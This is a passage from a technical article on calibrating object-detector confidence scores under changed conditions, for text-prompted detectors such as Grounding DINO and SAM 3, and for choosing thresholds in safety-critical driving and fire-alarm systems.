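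In a separate experiment on real data, the researchers trained and calibrated PETR on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. D-ECE was 10.1 without calibration, 8.5 with class-wise temperatures, 6.3 with Platt scaling and 5.1 with isotonic regression. The more flexible calibrators transferred better here, whereas Platt scaling did not in the synthetic fog.

### Changing the temperature for unusual objects

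*Query2Uncertainty* mainly proposes making the correction depend on how unusual the network's representation of an object is. By the last layer of these detectors, the query behind each box is a list of 256 numbers describing the object. The method has three steps.

1. Collect the queries behind correct detections on the training images and fit a density model to them for each class. The density is high for queries that resemble many of those examples.
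2. For each new box, calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which its normalised log-density differs from the average on the calibration set. Unusual boxes have a negative z.
3. Replace the shared temperature T with T × (1 + 0.2 × tanh(s × z)), where the calibration set determines both T and s.

If s is negative, unusual boxes get a higher temperature, which makes their scores less extreme. The Platt version adjusts the slope and the added term in the same way. The isotonic version fits its steps to a weighted sum of the score and z.

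The formula limits the change in temperature to 20%. With the invented detector's T of 1.69, the temperature can range from 1.35 to 2.03, so a raw score of 0.85 becomes between 0.78 and 0.70. The right score in the invented fog is 0.55, well outside that range. The limit prevents wild corrections, but it also lets the method only partly correct a severe shift.

The researchers fit s on ordinary images, so the method makes the stronger assumption that the relation between how unusual a box is and how unreliable it is also holds in bad conditions. The results suggest that this works only some of the time. On corrupted camera data, the adjustment lowered D-ECE from 10.3 to 9.7 for class-wise temperatures, from 8.0 to 7.8 for Platt scaling and from 7.4 to 7.2 for isotonic regression. With Platt scaling, the whole average gain came from darkness, where D-ECE fell from 8.9 to 7.0. In snow, fog,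 motion blur and excess brightness, the adjusted version was slightly worse than ordinary Platt scaling. Adjusted isotonic regression was also worse than the ordinary version in fog (6.9 against 5.9) and motion blur (6.7 against 6.3).

The adjustment worked better on other tests. In Singapore, it reduced the D-ECE of isotonic regression from 5.1 to 3.6. It also reduced LaECE, which accounts for how well the boxes fit, from 24.3 to 22.2 on corrupted camera data and from 11.1 to 9.3 on corrupted LiDAR data.

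The researchers applied the same idea to the detector's estimates of how uncertain each box's position is. For the LiDAR detector, this reduced the error of these estimates under five of the six corruptions, but under spatial misalignment the error rose from 7.6 to 8.9. This fits the explanation that a displaced scene doesn't look unusual.

The adjustment takes about 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics card. A simpler density model takes 0.6 milliseconds, but it leaves the camera detector's D-ECE under corruption at 7.43, almost the same as the 7.45 from plain isotonic regression. Replacing one shared temperature with class-wise isotonic regression lowers D-ECE much more, from 12.3 to 7.4, and needs no density model, so it is probably the better option to try first.

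### Classifiers that were already calibrated

Transferring a temperature looks less promising in studies of image classifiers. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 pretrained image networks on white blood cells. They left each network unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features, using images from one source, then tested the classifier on three datasets from other microscopes and laboratories.

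The average calibration error was 0.004 on images from the original source and 0.348 on the other datasets, where the classifiers were overconfident. A temperature fitted on the original source reduced the error on the other datasets only to 0.315, while an "oracle" temperature, fitted with all the new labels, reduced it to 0.070. The original temperature could do little because the classifiers were already nearly calibrated on the original source. The fitted temperature was therefore about 1, and dividing the logits by it barely changed the confidence scores.

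Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same problem with satellite and aerial images. They fitted temperatures on 400 clear images for each of four datasets and then added artificial cloud. At the middle of five severity levels, temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on Earth observation images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general ones. Almost all of these classifiers were overconfident under cloud, so the slight increase suggests many of the fitted temperatures were below 1, which raised confidence further.

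The 3D detectors probably differ from these classifiers because PETR and the LiDAR detector had large calibration errors in ordinary conditions, and their calibrators corrected an error that was also present in bad weather. A detector whose raw scores are already well calibrated in clear weather may behave more like these classifiers. If so, its low calibration error in clear weather is no reason to expect a low error in fog.

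Lehmann and colleagues also ranked 16 networks by calibration error on clear images and again under cloud. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Choosing the network with the best calibration on clear images would therefore have been little better than choosing at random. Among the other remedies they tried, averaging five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat but left large errors. A Gaussian process, a type of classifier with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

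### Refitting with a few labels

A few labels from the new conditions can be enough to refit a temperature. In a separate run, Sharma and Tapadiva fitted the temperature on a few labelled images from each new dataset and measured the calibration error on the rest.

| Labelled images from the new dataset | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None, uncalibrated | 0.351 |
| None, old temperature | 0.308 |
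| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.074 |

Fitting the temperature on 16 labeled images gave about 90% of the possible improvement, and 32 images gave about 95%. So few labels were enough partly because the classifiers were so overconfident that even a rough temperature was much better than none. Temperature scaling didn't restore the classifiers' accuracy, however. Even with the oracle temperature, the Brier score on the new datasets was 0.597, compared with 0.013 on the original source.

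Detectors may need more images, because boxes in the same street scene are less independent than separate images of single cells. Class-wise calibrators also need examples of every class, and 32 street images might not contain any trains.

Labeling data for calibration can take less work than full annotation. To fit a calibrator for D-ECE, reviewers only have to judge the boxes that the detector outputs, including whether a box is a duplicate. They have to search for missed objects only if the team also wants to choose new operating thresholds by LRP.

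With very few labels, refitting only part of the calibrator makes sense. In the invented fog example, a team could keep the old Platt slope of 0.25 and change b until the mean score equals the overall precision of 0.51. This gives b = −0.20 and reduces D-ECE from 20 points to about 1. Estimating the overall precision takes few labels, since 100 independent boxes give a standard error of 0.05. The approach works here because precision fell equally in both groups. If fog affected only distant cars, one new value of b could not correct the scores of both distant and near cars.

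### Recalibration without labels

Scores alone are not enough to determine whether a calibrator still works. The hypothetical detector gives the same scores in fog as in the original conditions, so any method that uses only the scores would make the same correction in both. Every label-free method therefore needs further information and an assumption about how the conditions have changed.

The simplest approach is to give some calibration images more weight. Suppose 90% of the calibration boxes come from daytime and 10% from dusk, but in use the split is even. If boxes with a score of 0.85 have a precision of 0.80 by day and 0.60 at dusk, their overall precision is 0.78 in the calibration set but 0.70 in use. Giving each dusk box nine times the weight of a daytime box corrects this. The method assumes that precision within each condition stays the same, and it requires examples of every condition,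 so it can't correct for fog if the calibration set has no foggy images. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. In this example, an estimate from 1,000 weighted boxes is about as noisy as one from 360 equally weighted boxes.

Other methods assume that only the class mix has changed and estimate the new mix from the model's predictions. Sharma and Tapadiva tested one on blood cell images, and it reduced accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset and class mix. The method's assumption didn't hold because the new microscopes had also changed how the cells looked.

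One can also adjust the network's features, commonly by subtracting each feature's average over a batch of new images and dividing by its spread, so that the new features have the same centre and scale as the old ones. This goes wrong if the new batch has a different class mix. In a batch where 80% of the cells are neutrophils, the average mostly describes neutrophils, so subtracting it removes information about the class. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore averaged each predicted class separately and gave the classes equal weight, which lowered the calibration error from 0.348 to 0.290. Adding the old temperature lowered it to 0.254, but an oracle temperature alone reached 0.070. They recommend batches of at least 32 images. In a detector, changing the features would also change the boxes, so the old calibrator would need to be checked again.

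*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images by comparing the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. CLIP's raw scores are nearly equal for all classes, so the method first fits a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the classifier's scores. It then combines the two sets of predictions and measures how well the classifier agrees with the result. The estimated error rate was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method.

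Li and colleagues don't use this estimate to recalibrate the classifier, but a team could use a similar one to choose b in Platt scaling. If the estimate of overall precision in the invented fog were off by 6.5 points, D-ECE would be about 6 or 7 points, still below the 12 points from the old temperature. Someone would first have to develop and test a version that works on a detector's boxes. The two models might also make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make precision look too high.

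### Moving a calibrator to another detector

Teams often replace a detector while the conditions it runs in stay the same. They should normally fit a new calibrator rather than reuse the old one, because running the new detector on the old labelled calibration images and refitting takes little computation. This works only if the new detector was not trained on those images, and a team can easily train on them when it adds all its labelled data to the next training run.

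Reusing the old calibrator on a new detector can make calibrated scores badly wrong. In the section on fitting, Platt scaling with a = 2.7 and b = 1.1 corrected a detector whose focal loss had distorted its scores. Suppose the next detector uses another loss and gives calibrated scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The old calibrator would change them to 0.99, 0.75 and 0.01.

A calibrator may not transfer between two detectors with the same architecture. Longer training on larger images improved Deformable DETR's calibration on Cityscapes so much that a correction fitted to the first version would have been wrong for the second. A calibrator is more likely to transfer between training runs that differ only in their random initialization, or from a network to a compressed copy of it, but a team still has to check it on labelled images. Changing the prompt of a text-prompted detector also requires this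 check.

### Deciding whether to keep, refit or drop a calibrator

1. If only the detector has changed, refit on the old calibration images, after making sure that none of them were in its training data.
2. If the conditions have changed, draw a random sample of images from many different places or recordings. Have people judge every box that scores above the threshold used for fitting. A few hundred boxes are enough for a first check.
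3. Compare the mean calibrated score with the precision, first for all boxes and then by score range and for the most common classes. With 200 independent boxes, the standard error of the overall precision is at most about 0.035. It will be larger in practice, so resample whole images to estimate it.
4. Keep the calibrator if the confidence interval rules out any gap large enough to matter in use. If the interval is too wide to tell, collect more labels.
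5. Otherwise, refit as much as the sample allows. Start with b alone, then fit the slope as well, and use class-wise or isotonic calibrators only with enough boxes per class. Test the raw scores, the old calibrator and the new one on images that played no part in the refit.
6. Drop the old calibrator if the raw scores do clearly better and there are too few labels to refit. A difference as small as the 0.8 points on Obj45K is not a strong reason to do so.
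7. Choose the operating thresholds again, even if the calibrator stays, because an old threshold may now let through many more false positives.
8. If conditions alternate, as with clear weather and fog, fit a calibrator for each, provided the system can reliably tell them apart. If it can't, fit a single one on a mix that matches actual use.
9. If no labels are available yet, keep a calibrator that corrected a large error in the original conditions, since most of that correction may still apply. Don't treat its scores as probabilities in the new conditions until someone has checked a labelled sample.

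## Detectors prompted with text

A text-prompted detector has no fixed class list to fit a calibrator on. It scores each box by how well the image region matches the query, so a calibrator fitted for one query may be wrong for another.

### From similarity to score

The detector turns the query into a list of numbers t and each candidate region into a list v of the same length. It then measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

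cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

YOLO-World takes the cosine similarity between the region's embedding and the query's embedding, multiplies it by a learned scale, adds a learned shift, and applies a sigmoid. OWL-ViT does the same, but computes the scale and shift separately for each region. Grounding DINO takes the unnormalized dot product of the region's embedding with the embedding of each token in the query, and reports the highest score.

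The learned scale and offset can magnify small differences in similarity. For example, if a detector multiplies the cosine by 20 and subtracts 6, a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.50 and a cosine of 0.25 gives 0.27.

A team can fit one calibrator for each of COCO's 80 classes. Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression cut Grounding DINO's LaECE0 from 13.8 to 7.7 in that setting. But "dog", "brown dog" and "dog behind a fence" are three different queries, and users can always write new ones that have no labelled images, so a team can't fit a calibrator for every query.

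### The effect of object size

*Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) tested three detectors on 640 image-category pairs from COCO (eight categories with 80 images each). Each query was "a" plus the category name. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels and large ones at least 96 × 96.

| Detector | Mean score, small objects | Mean score, large objects | Correlation of score with log area |
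|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.180 | 0.520 | 0.58 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 | 0.36 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 | 0.64 |

The pattern also appeared on LVIS, where Grounding DINO's mean score rose from 0.110 for small objects to 0.301 for large ones.

Detectors make more errors on small objects, so lower scores for them may be appropriate. Grounding DINO's AP was 0.430 for small objects and 0.704 for large ones. However, its scores were too low relative to its precision at every object size. Grounding DINO is trained with focal loss, which alone could explain much of this underconfidence.

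It is unclear whether confidence scores are worse calibrated for small objects than for large ones. Soon and Hsieh report a slightly better expected calibration error (ECE) for small objects, 0.102 against 0.110, but a larger mean gap between score and precision, −0.384 against −0.205. The two measures must weight the detections differently, because under the same weighting the ECE could not be smaller than the absolute value of the mean gap. The paper doesn't explain how either figure was averaged. If the mean gap counts every score bin equally, a few bins with few detections could produce most of it.

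### The effect of wording

In a second experiment, Soon and Hsieh kept the image and object the same but made the query more generic, from "a dog" to "a pet", "an animal" and "an object". Grounding DINO's mean score fell from 0.403 to 0.194. This drop is a clearer fault than the effect of size, because a box around a dog is a correct answer to all four queries.

A third experiment varied size and wording together. The table gives Grounding DINO's mean scores.

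| Objects | Specific query | Generic query |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.409 | 0.187 |
| Small | 0.171 | 0.071 |

The generic query lowers the mean score by 0.22 for large objects and by only 0.10 for small ones. Soon and Hsieh call this a floor effect, since small objects already score close to zero. Converting the means to logits removes most of the difference, leaving drops of 1.10 for large objects and 0.99 for small ones. A generic query therefore acts roughly like subtracting 1 from every logit.

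As with DETR's shifted logits, Platt scaling can correct this but a single temperature can't, because it would have to be about 4.0 for large objects and 1.6 for small ones. These values are approximate, since the logit of a mean score is not the mean of the logits.

### Why size and wording might matter

Soon and Hsieh explain the effect of size by averaging. They treat a region's features as the mean of many pixel-level features, each with some random noise. A small region has fewer pixels to average, so its features point in a less accurate direction, which lowers the cosine:

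mean score ≈ cos θ × (1 − κ / (2a))

Here θ is the angle between the query and the region's noise-free features, a is the region's area in pixels, and κ measures the noise.

The derivation assumes that the noise averages out across pixels, that κ is the same for every object, and that the score is the cosine itself. The first assumption is doubtful because blur and glare affect neighbouring pixels together, and the third leaves out the learned scaling before the sigmoid.

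The formula also predicts the wrong pattern across sizes. If a 20 × 20 pixel object scores 0.18 and very large objects score 0.52, the smaller object's shortfall is 0.34. A 60 × 60 pixel object has nine times the area, so its shortfall should be one ninth of that, about 0.04, and its score about 0.48. The measured mean for medium objects was 0.317. Noise may still contribute to the size effect. Soon and Hsieh found no sign that occlusion was responsible, but they acknowledge that they did not separate size from image resolution, background clutter or the quality of the candidate boxes.

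They attribute the effect of wording to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In their account, CLIP's training places "a dog" close to pictures of dogs, while "an object" is only loosely related to everything. However, they tested wording only on Grounding DINO, whose text encoder is BERT, a language model trained on text alone, so CLIP's training can't be the direct cause there. The cause may instead be that Grounding DINO's training data contained few boxes labelled "an object".

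### A temperature that depends on size

To correct for size, Soon and Hsieh raise the score to a power:

corrected score = s^(1/T)

They call this temperature scaling, but it divides the logarithm of the score by T, whereas the usual method divides the logit. The table compares the two methods at T = 1.28, their value for small objects.

| Raw score | Score to the power 1/T | Logit divided by T |
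|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The power raises every score between 0 and 1, including 0.5, which suits an underconfident detector.

The method needs no labels, so the temperature T does not depend on whether the boxes are correct. For each size group, T is the standard deviation of the log scores divided by the standard deviation for large objects, which gives all groups the same spread after correction. T is 1.28 for small objects, 1.06 for medium and 1 for large. The correction improved calibration because the scores happened to be too low, and the same T would worsen the calibration of an overconfident detector.

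The correction reduced ECE from 0.102 to 0.047 for small objects and from 0.079 to 0.040 for medium ones. ECE for large objects stayed at 0.110. On 79 image-category pairs with both small and large objects, the share of small objects found by the ten highest-scoring boxes rose from 0.347 to 0.415. But AP over all boxes fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the correction also moved wrong small boxes above correct large ones. Ranking by raw score would keep the original AP but lose the gain in recall.

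If labelled images are available, a version of Platt scaling that also uses box size, like those by Küppers and colleagues, is probably a better choice, because it would fit the size effect to actual precision and could also correct the scores of large objects.

### A threshold for each prompt

A shared confidence threshold can find very different proportions of small and large objects. Soon and Hsieh had to lower the threshold to 0.129 to find half of the small objects, while 0.476 was low enough to find half of the large ones.

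They also used the labels to choose the best threshold for each object size. This improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by 0.102 for large objects but only 0.001 for small ones. They conclude that no threshold can recover the useful signal for small objects. A simpler explanation is that the shared threshold was already about right for small objects. An AP of 0.430 shows that the scores still separate many correct small boxes from incorrect ones.

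The wording of a prompt also affects confidence scores. In the plant study *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, one object may score 0.78 or 0.15 depending on the prompt. The researchers searched for the prompts that best detected cowpea flowers. On computer-generated images, the thresholds with the best F1 were 0.41 for SAM 3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO-World and 0.10 for OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT. A shared threshold of 0.5 would have removed nearly all the detections from YOLO-World and OWLv2.

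These values don't carry over to other tasks. *From Pixels to Concepts* tuned its thresholds on LVIS and got a higher value for OWLv2 (0.2) than for YOLO-World (0.15), whereas YOLO-World had the higher value on flowers. The two studies used different versions of both models, which may explain part of the reversal.

Prompts can also change how a detector ranks its boxes, and a calibrator that uses only the score cannot correct the ranking. On real photographs of flowers, OWLv2 had an AP of 0.001 with the prompt "a flower" and 0.350 with "a closed bud". The researchers suspect that "bud" matches small objects better, but they advise against using the word because it would also pick up real buds. Adding a bouquet emoji to a long prompt raised YOLO-World's AP from 0.299 to 0.374.

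Other queries in the list also affect the results. The researchers always gave YOLO-World an empty query as a second class. Some weak matches then went to the empty query instead of the flower query, which removed many false positives.

The exact prompt list is therefore part of the detector. A team that knows what it wants to find can finalize the prompts first, then treat each one as a class with its own threshold and, if there are enough detections, its own calibrator.

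### SAM 3's presence score

A single similarity score has to answer two questions: whether the image contains anything that fits the query, and whether this particular box fits it. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, separate them. SAM 3 is a model from Meta that finds and outlines every object matching a short noun phrase. Its detector is based on DETR and has 200 object queries, plus one "presence token" that estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image. The final score is

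score of box i = P(concept is present) × P(box i matches, given that it is present)

The presence score learns from all training images, while the box scores learn only from images that contain the concept.

If the presence score is 0.9, two boxes with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get final scores of 0.72 and 0.54. If it is 0.5, the final scores are 0.40 and 0.30, and a threshold of 0.5 removes both boxes. An error in the presence score therefore affects every box for that query.

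In a counting test where the objects were known to be in the image, Carion and colleagues got 94.0% of the counts right on one benchmark without the presence score and 89.3% with it. A user who knows that an object is present can set the presence score to 1.

The presence token helps SAM 3 reject absent concepts. Adding it raised the correlation between predicted and actual presence from 0.77 to 0.82, although F1 on images that contain the concept fell from 65.4 to 63.4. In a separate experiment, training on 30 hard negatives per image (phrases that an earlier SAM 3 had wrongly matched) raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. The choice of negative examples may therefore matter more than the token.

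Carion and colleagues count only predictions that score above 0.5, which they say enforces good calibration. But a detector that gave every correct box 0.51 and every wrong box 0.49 would do perfectly on this test, even though its scores would be far from calibrated.

### Setting thresholds for rival detectors

A cut-off of 0.5 would be unfair to detectors that give lower scores. According to *From Pixels to Concepts*, the SAM 3 team tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 for OWLv2 and Grounding DINO on LVIS, and kept the one with the highest cgF1. This measure multiplies F1 on images that contain the concept by the correlation between the concept's predicted and actual presence. The team then used the same threshold on all other datasets.

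This gives each competing model a suitable threshold on LVIS, but assumes that the same threshold suits other queries. Grounding DINO's cgF1 for boxes was 15.1 on LVIS and 3.4 on the main part of SAM 3's benchmark, which has many misleading phrases. SAM 3 scored 40.6 and 55.7 respectively. An unsuitable threshold may explain some of Grounding DINO's lower score on the second benchmark, but SAM 3 also had the advantage of training on similar data.

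*From Pixels to Concepts* used nearly the same procedure on 2,146 edited images, each paired with a plausible but wrong query. Some edits change an object's surface (a suitcase with a giraffe pattern, queried as "giraffe"). Others change the background (a teddy bear in snow, queried as "polar bear") or the material (an aeroplane-shaped cloud, queried as "real airplane"). The table gives the percentage of wrong queries that each detector accepted.

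| Detector | Threshold | Surface | Background | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OWLv2 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |

At the threshold chosen on LVIS, Grounding DINO accepted almost every query. SAM 3 rejected most of the wrong queries about surfaces and backgrounds but accepted two thirds of those about materials, so a separate presence score isn't guaranteed to be reliable. When a language model, GPT-5.5, inspected SAM 3's results before accepting them, the share of wrong material queries accepted fell to 29.2%.

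### Classes the calibrator has not seen

There is little evidence on how well calibration works for unseen classes. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* cites 2024 work by Wang and colleagues in which existing calibration methods failed on unseen classes in CLIP-based models. Penquitt and colleagues got good results for Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World, but they fitted and tested their calibrators on the same classes, so their results don't show whether calibration works on unseen ones.

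The wording experiment indicates how large the error could be. Suppose a shared calibrator leaves the scores for familiar queries unchanged because they are already calibrated. If a new query lowers every logit by 1, boxes that are correct 80% of the time get a score of 0.60. A useful test would be to fit one calibrator on 60 of COCO's classes, evaluate it on the other 20, and repeat with different splits.

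Unseen classes can also be ambiguous. "Mouse", for example, can mean an animal or a computer accessory. Carion and colleagues point out that if half of the training labels follow one meaning of a phrase and half the other, the model minimises its loss by giving both meanings a score of 0.5. Those scores may be calibrated, but the user gets two conflicting sets of boxes. SAM 3 therefore learns two interpretations and predicts which is more likely to be right.

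Fine-tuning on a short class list can also harm detection of classes outside the list. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OWLv2 for a narrow task and then tested it on 21,861 COCO objects from such classes. The detector still put boxes on most of the objects but largely stopped naming them correctly. The share of objects covered by the top 300 regions at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 98.0% to 78.0%, while AP fell from 55.6 to 7.2.

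Calibration can repair only part of such damage. Rescaling the logits doesn't bring back a region that has dropped out of the top 300, but it might help with the class names. Bui and colleagues cite Mai and colleagues (2024), who found that much of the apparent loss came from the fine-tuned classes having logits on a different scale from the others. Adjusting these scales could help a detector that gives each box only its highest-scoring class, because the classes compete for the box.

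Bui and colleagues argue that no measurement on the narrow task, including calibration, can identify the loss of coverage, because the test images contain no labelled objects outside the list. They recovered some of the coverage by mixing a quarter of the original model's weights back in, which lowered accuracy on the narrow task by at most 2.47 points.

### Boxes without a score

Multimodal language models can also locate objects, usually by writing box coordinates as text, often without a confidence score. In the comparison by Carion and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 had a higher F1 than OWLv2 on images that contained the concept (46.1 against 42.0), but its correlation for presence was only 0.29, against OWLv2's 0.57. Gemini was therefore worse at recognising that an object was absent. When boxes have no scores, a user cannot respond to this problem by raising the confidence threshold, as they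 could with a scored detector.

A calibrator has nothing to rescale when a model writes out boxes without confidence scores. A team could ask the model for a confidence score with each box, or use the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, if the provider makes them available. Either would be a raw score that the team would have to check against labelled boxes before treating it as a probability.

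## Using confidence scores in safety-critical systems

A confidence score affects safety only through the actions it leads to. In a car, software typically drops boxes that score below a threshold, links the rest across frames (tracking), combines them with radar or LiDAR data (sensor fusion), and decides whether to brake. In a hospital, a box on a scan may prompt a radiologist to check the marked area or lead to the patient being referred.

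A fire alarm is a simpler case because it has only two states. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two small public detectors on 4,306 images, counting an alarm whenever the highest-scoring box in an image reached the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To miss about 5%, the first needed a threshold of 0.28 and the second needed 0.42. Copying a threshold from one detector to another can therefore double the number of missed fires.

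### A threshold based on costs

If the scores are calibrated, the threshold can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that there is a pedestrian ahead, let a needless braking cost 1 and let a missed pedestrian cost λ. Braking has an expected cost of 1 − p, and driving on has an expected cost of λp. Braking is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 0.05. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.01. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose the same rule for deciding which boxes a driving system should keep, and let the user choose λ.

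These thresholds are far below the scores that most calibration studies examine. For D-ECE, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted their calibrators on boxes scoring above 0.30 and tested them either on boxes in that range or at operating thresholds chosen using LRP, which weights misses and false alarms equally. A good result above 0.30 is no evidence that boxes scoring 0.05 are correct 5% of the time.

Small calibration errors matter a lot at low scores. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.03, but 80 of them contain pedestrians. If missing a pedestrian counts 20 times as much as braking unnecessarily (λ = 20), the car ignores all 1,000 boxes, for a total loss of 80 × 20 = 1,600. Braking for all of them would have given a loss of 920. The gap between score and precision is only 5 percentage points, which would look minor in a reliability diagram.

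A team that wants to use such a threshold needs many labelled boxes, with scores down to about 0.01. At a precision of 0.05, the standard error from 2,000 independent boxes is about 0.005, which is just small enough to distinguish 0.04 from 0.06.

The rule also can't apply to single boxes in single frames. A camera that takes 30 images per second and produces one false alarm per 1,000 images would trigger needless braking about every half minute, so the p in the formula has to be the probability after tracking and fusion.

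### Combining frames and sensors

Tracking reduces intermittent errors but not persistent ones. If a detector misses each pedestrian in 20% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in five frames in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. A detector that never finds 2% of pedestrians, perhaps because of dark clothing, and misses the others in 18.4% of frames has the same miss rate per frame. But its chance of missing a pedestrian in all five frames is about 0.02, some 60 times higher.

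False alarms also persist across frames. Suppose half of all tracked candidates are real pedestrians, and a poster of a person gets a calibrated score of 0.6 in five successive frames. A tracker that treats the frames as independent evidence raises the odds of 1.5 to the fifth power, which gives a probability of 0.88. Because all five frames show the same poster, the probability should stay close to 0.6.

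Sensor fusion needs calibrated scores from each sensor and the base rate of real objects among the candidates. If a camera gives a candidate 0.6 and LiDAR gives it 0.7, and their errors are independent, the combined probability is 0.78 when half of all candidates are real. When only a tenth are real, it is 0.97, because both scores are then much further above the base rate. Heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, which breaks the independence assumption and makes the combined probability too extreme.

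In the best-documented field failure of this kind, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. With each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Better-calibrated scores alone would not have fixed this tracking problem.

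### What a good average can hide

A detector can be perfectly calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group of objects. In the next example, 1,000 boxes each have a score of 0.04, half from daytime images and half from night images.

| Boxes | Mean score | Pedestrians | Precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 by day | 0.04 | 5 | 0.01 | 3 points too high |
| 500 by night | 0.04 | 35 | 0.07 | 3 points too low |
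| All 1,000 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.04 | 0 |

The calibration error for the pooled boxes is zero. With λ = 20 and a threshold of 0.048, the car does not brake for any of the 1,000 boxes and misses 40 pedestrians, for a loss of 40 × 20 = 800. Braking only for the night-time boxes would reduce the loss to 565, with 465 from needless braking and 100 from the 5 pedestrians missed by day.

Calibration reports for safety uses need separate figures for the groups that matter, such as small, distant or partly hidden people, night scenes, and boxes near the image edge. Text-prompted detectors especially need this, since their scores depend strongly on object size. If calibration differs between groups, a team can add the group or the box size as an input to the calibrator. But with 20 groups and 95% confidence intervals, about one group will look miscalibrated by chance even if none is.

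An average can hide failures on rare objects. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all wheelchair users loses only 0.1 percentage points of recall. Missed objects have no score to calibrate, and they can be the main problem. Taylor and colleagues cite a test by Oksuz and colleagues in which a Faster R-CNN trained on one driving dataset and tested on another missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections were wrong. Sandireddy found fires for which the detector produced no box even at a score of 0.001, so changing the threshold could not have helped.

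Calibration also leaves a gap for unfamiliar objects, because a calibration set contains few or none of them. Good results on familiar classes do not rule out overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. The six road-user classifiers that Melotti and colleagues tested had average F-scores between 93% and 99% on the classes they were trained on, yet they also gave high confidence scores to trees and poles. Huseljic and colleagues describe a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians. They think the system should recognise such a scene as unfamiliar and hand over control to the driver.

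### Self-Aware Object Detection

Oksuz and colleagues turned this demand into a test in 2023, which they call Self-Aware Object Detection. A detector has to do three things: accept or reject each image as a whole, give calibrated scores to the boxes in accepted images, and keep working when conditions change. The researchers built one version of the test for everyday photographs and one for driving. Each version has

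- 45,000 images with familiar objects, from a different dataset than the training images;
- three corrupted copies of each of these, with mild, medium and severe noise, blur, fog and similar effects;
- 110,000 images without any familiar objects, which the detector should reject.

Rejecting an image counts as an error if the corruption is mild or moderate, but not if it is severe, because a severely corrupted image may no longer show enough for a detector to find anything.

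The researchers rejected an image if the average of 1 − score over its three highest-scoring boxes exceeded a limit. They had no unfamiliar images for setting the limit, so they made some by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. The average separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, with an AUROC of 94% to 95% on everyday photographs and 97% to 98% on driving images. Adding up the uncertainty of all boxes, instead of averaging over the top three, gave Faster R-CNN an AUROC of 20.9% on everyday photographs, far worse than guessing.

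The AUROC was over 99% for pictures of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images, but only 84% to 86% for the harder case of everyday scenes with other kinds of objects.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of rejection, accuracy and calibration, so a weakness in any of them lowers it. Deformable DETR scored highest on everyday photographs, at 43.5%, and ATSS scored highest on driving images, at 44.7%. Oksuz and colleagues concluded that such detectors need extra care before anyone deploys them in safety-critical applications.

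Calibration error does little to lower these scores. Deformable DETR's LaECE was 16.4% on ordinary test images and 17.9% on corrupted ones, but setting both to zero in the formula raises its overall score only from 43.5% to 44.8%. The score is low mainly because the detector's LRP error was 72.3% on ordinary images and 81.9% on corrupted ones.

The rejection rule can also give the wrong result. It would accept an image with three clearly visible cars and a flock of sheep, because the image has three confident boxes. It may reject an image of an ordinary empty road, because there are no confident boxes.

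Later work has mostly taken up parts of the test. Kuzucu and colleagues continued with the calibration part in 2024. *Query2Uncertainty* noted that 3D detection still had no unified benchmark for uncertainty and proposed one based on nuScenes.

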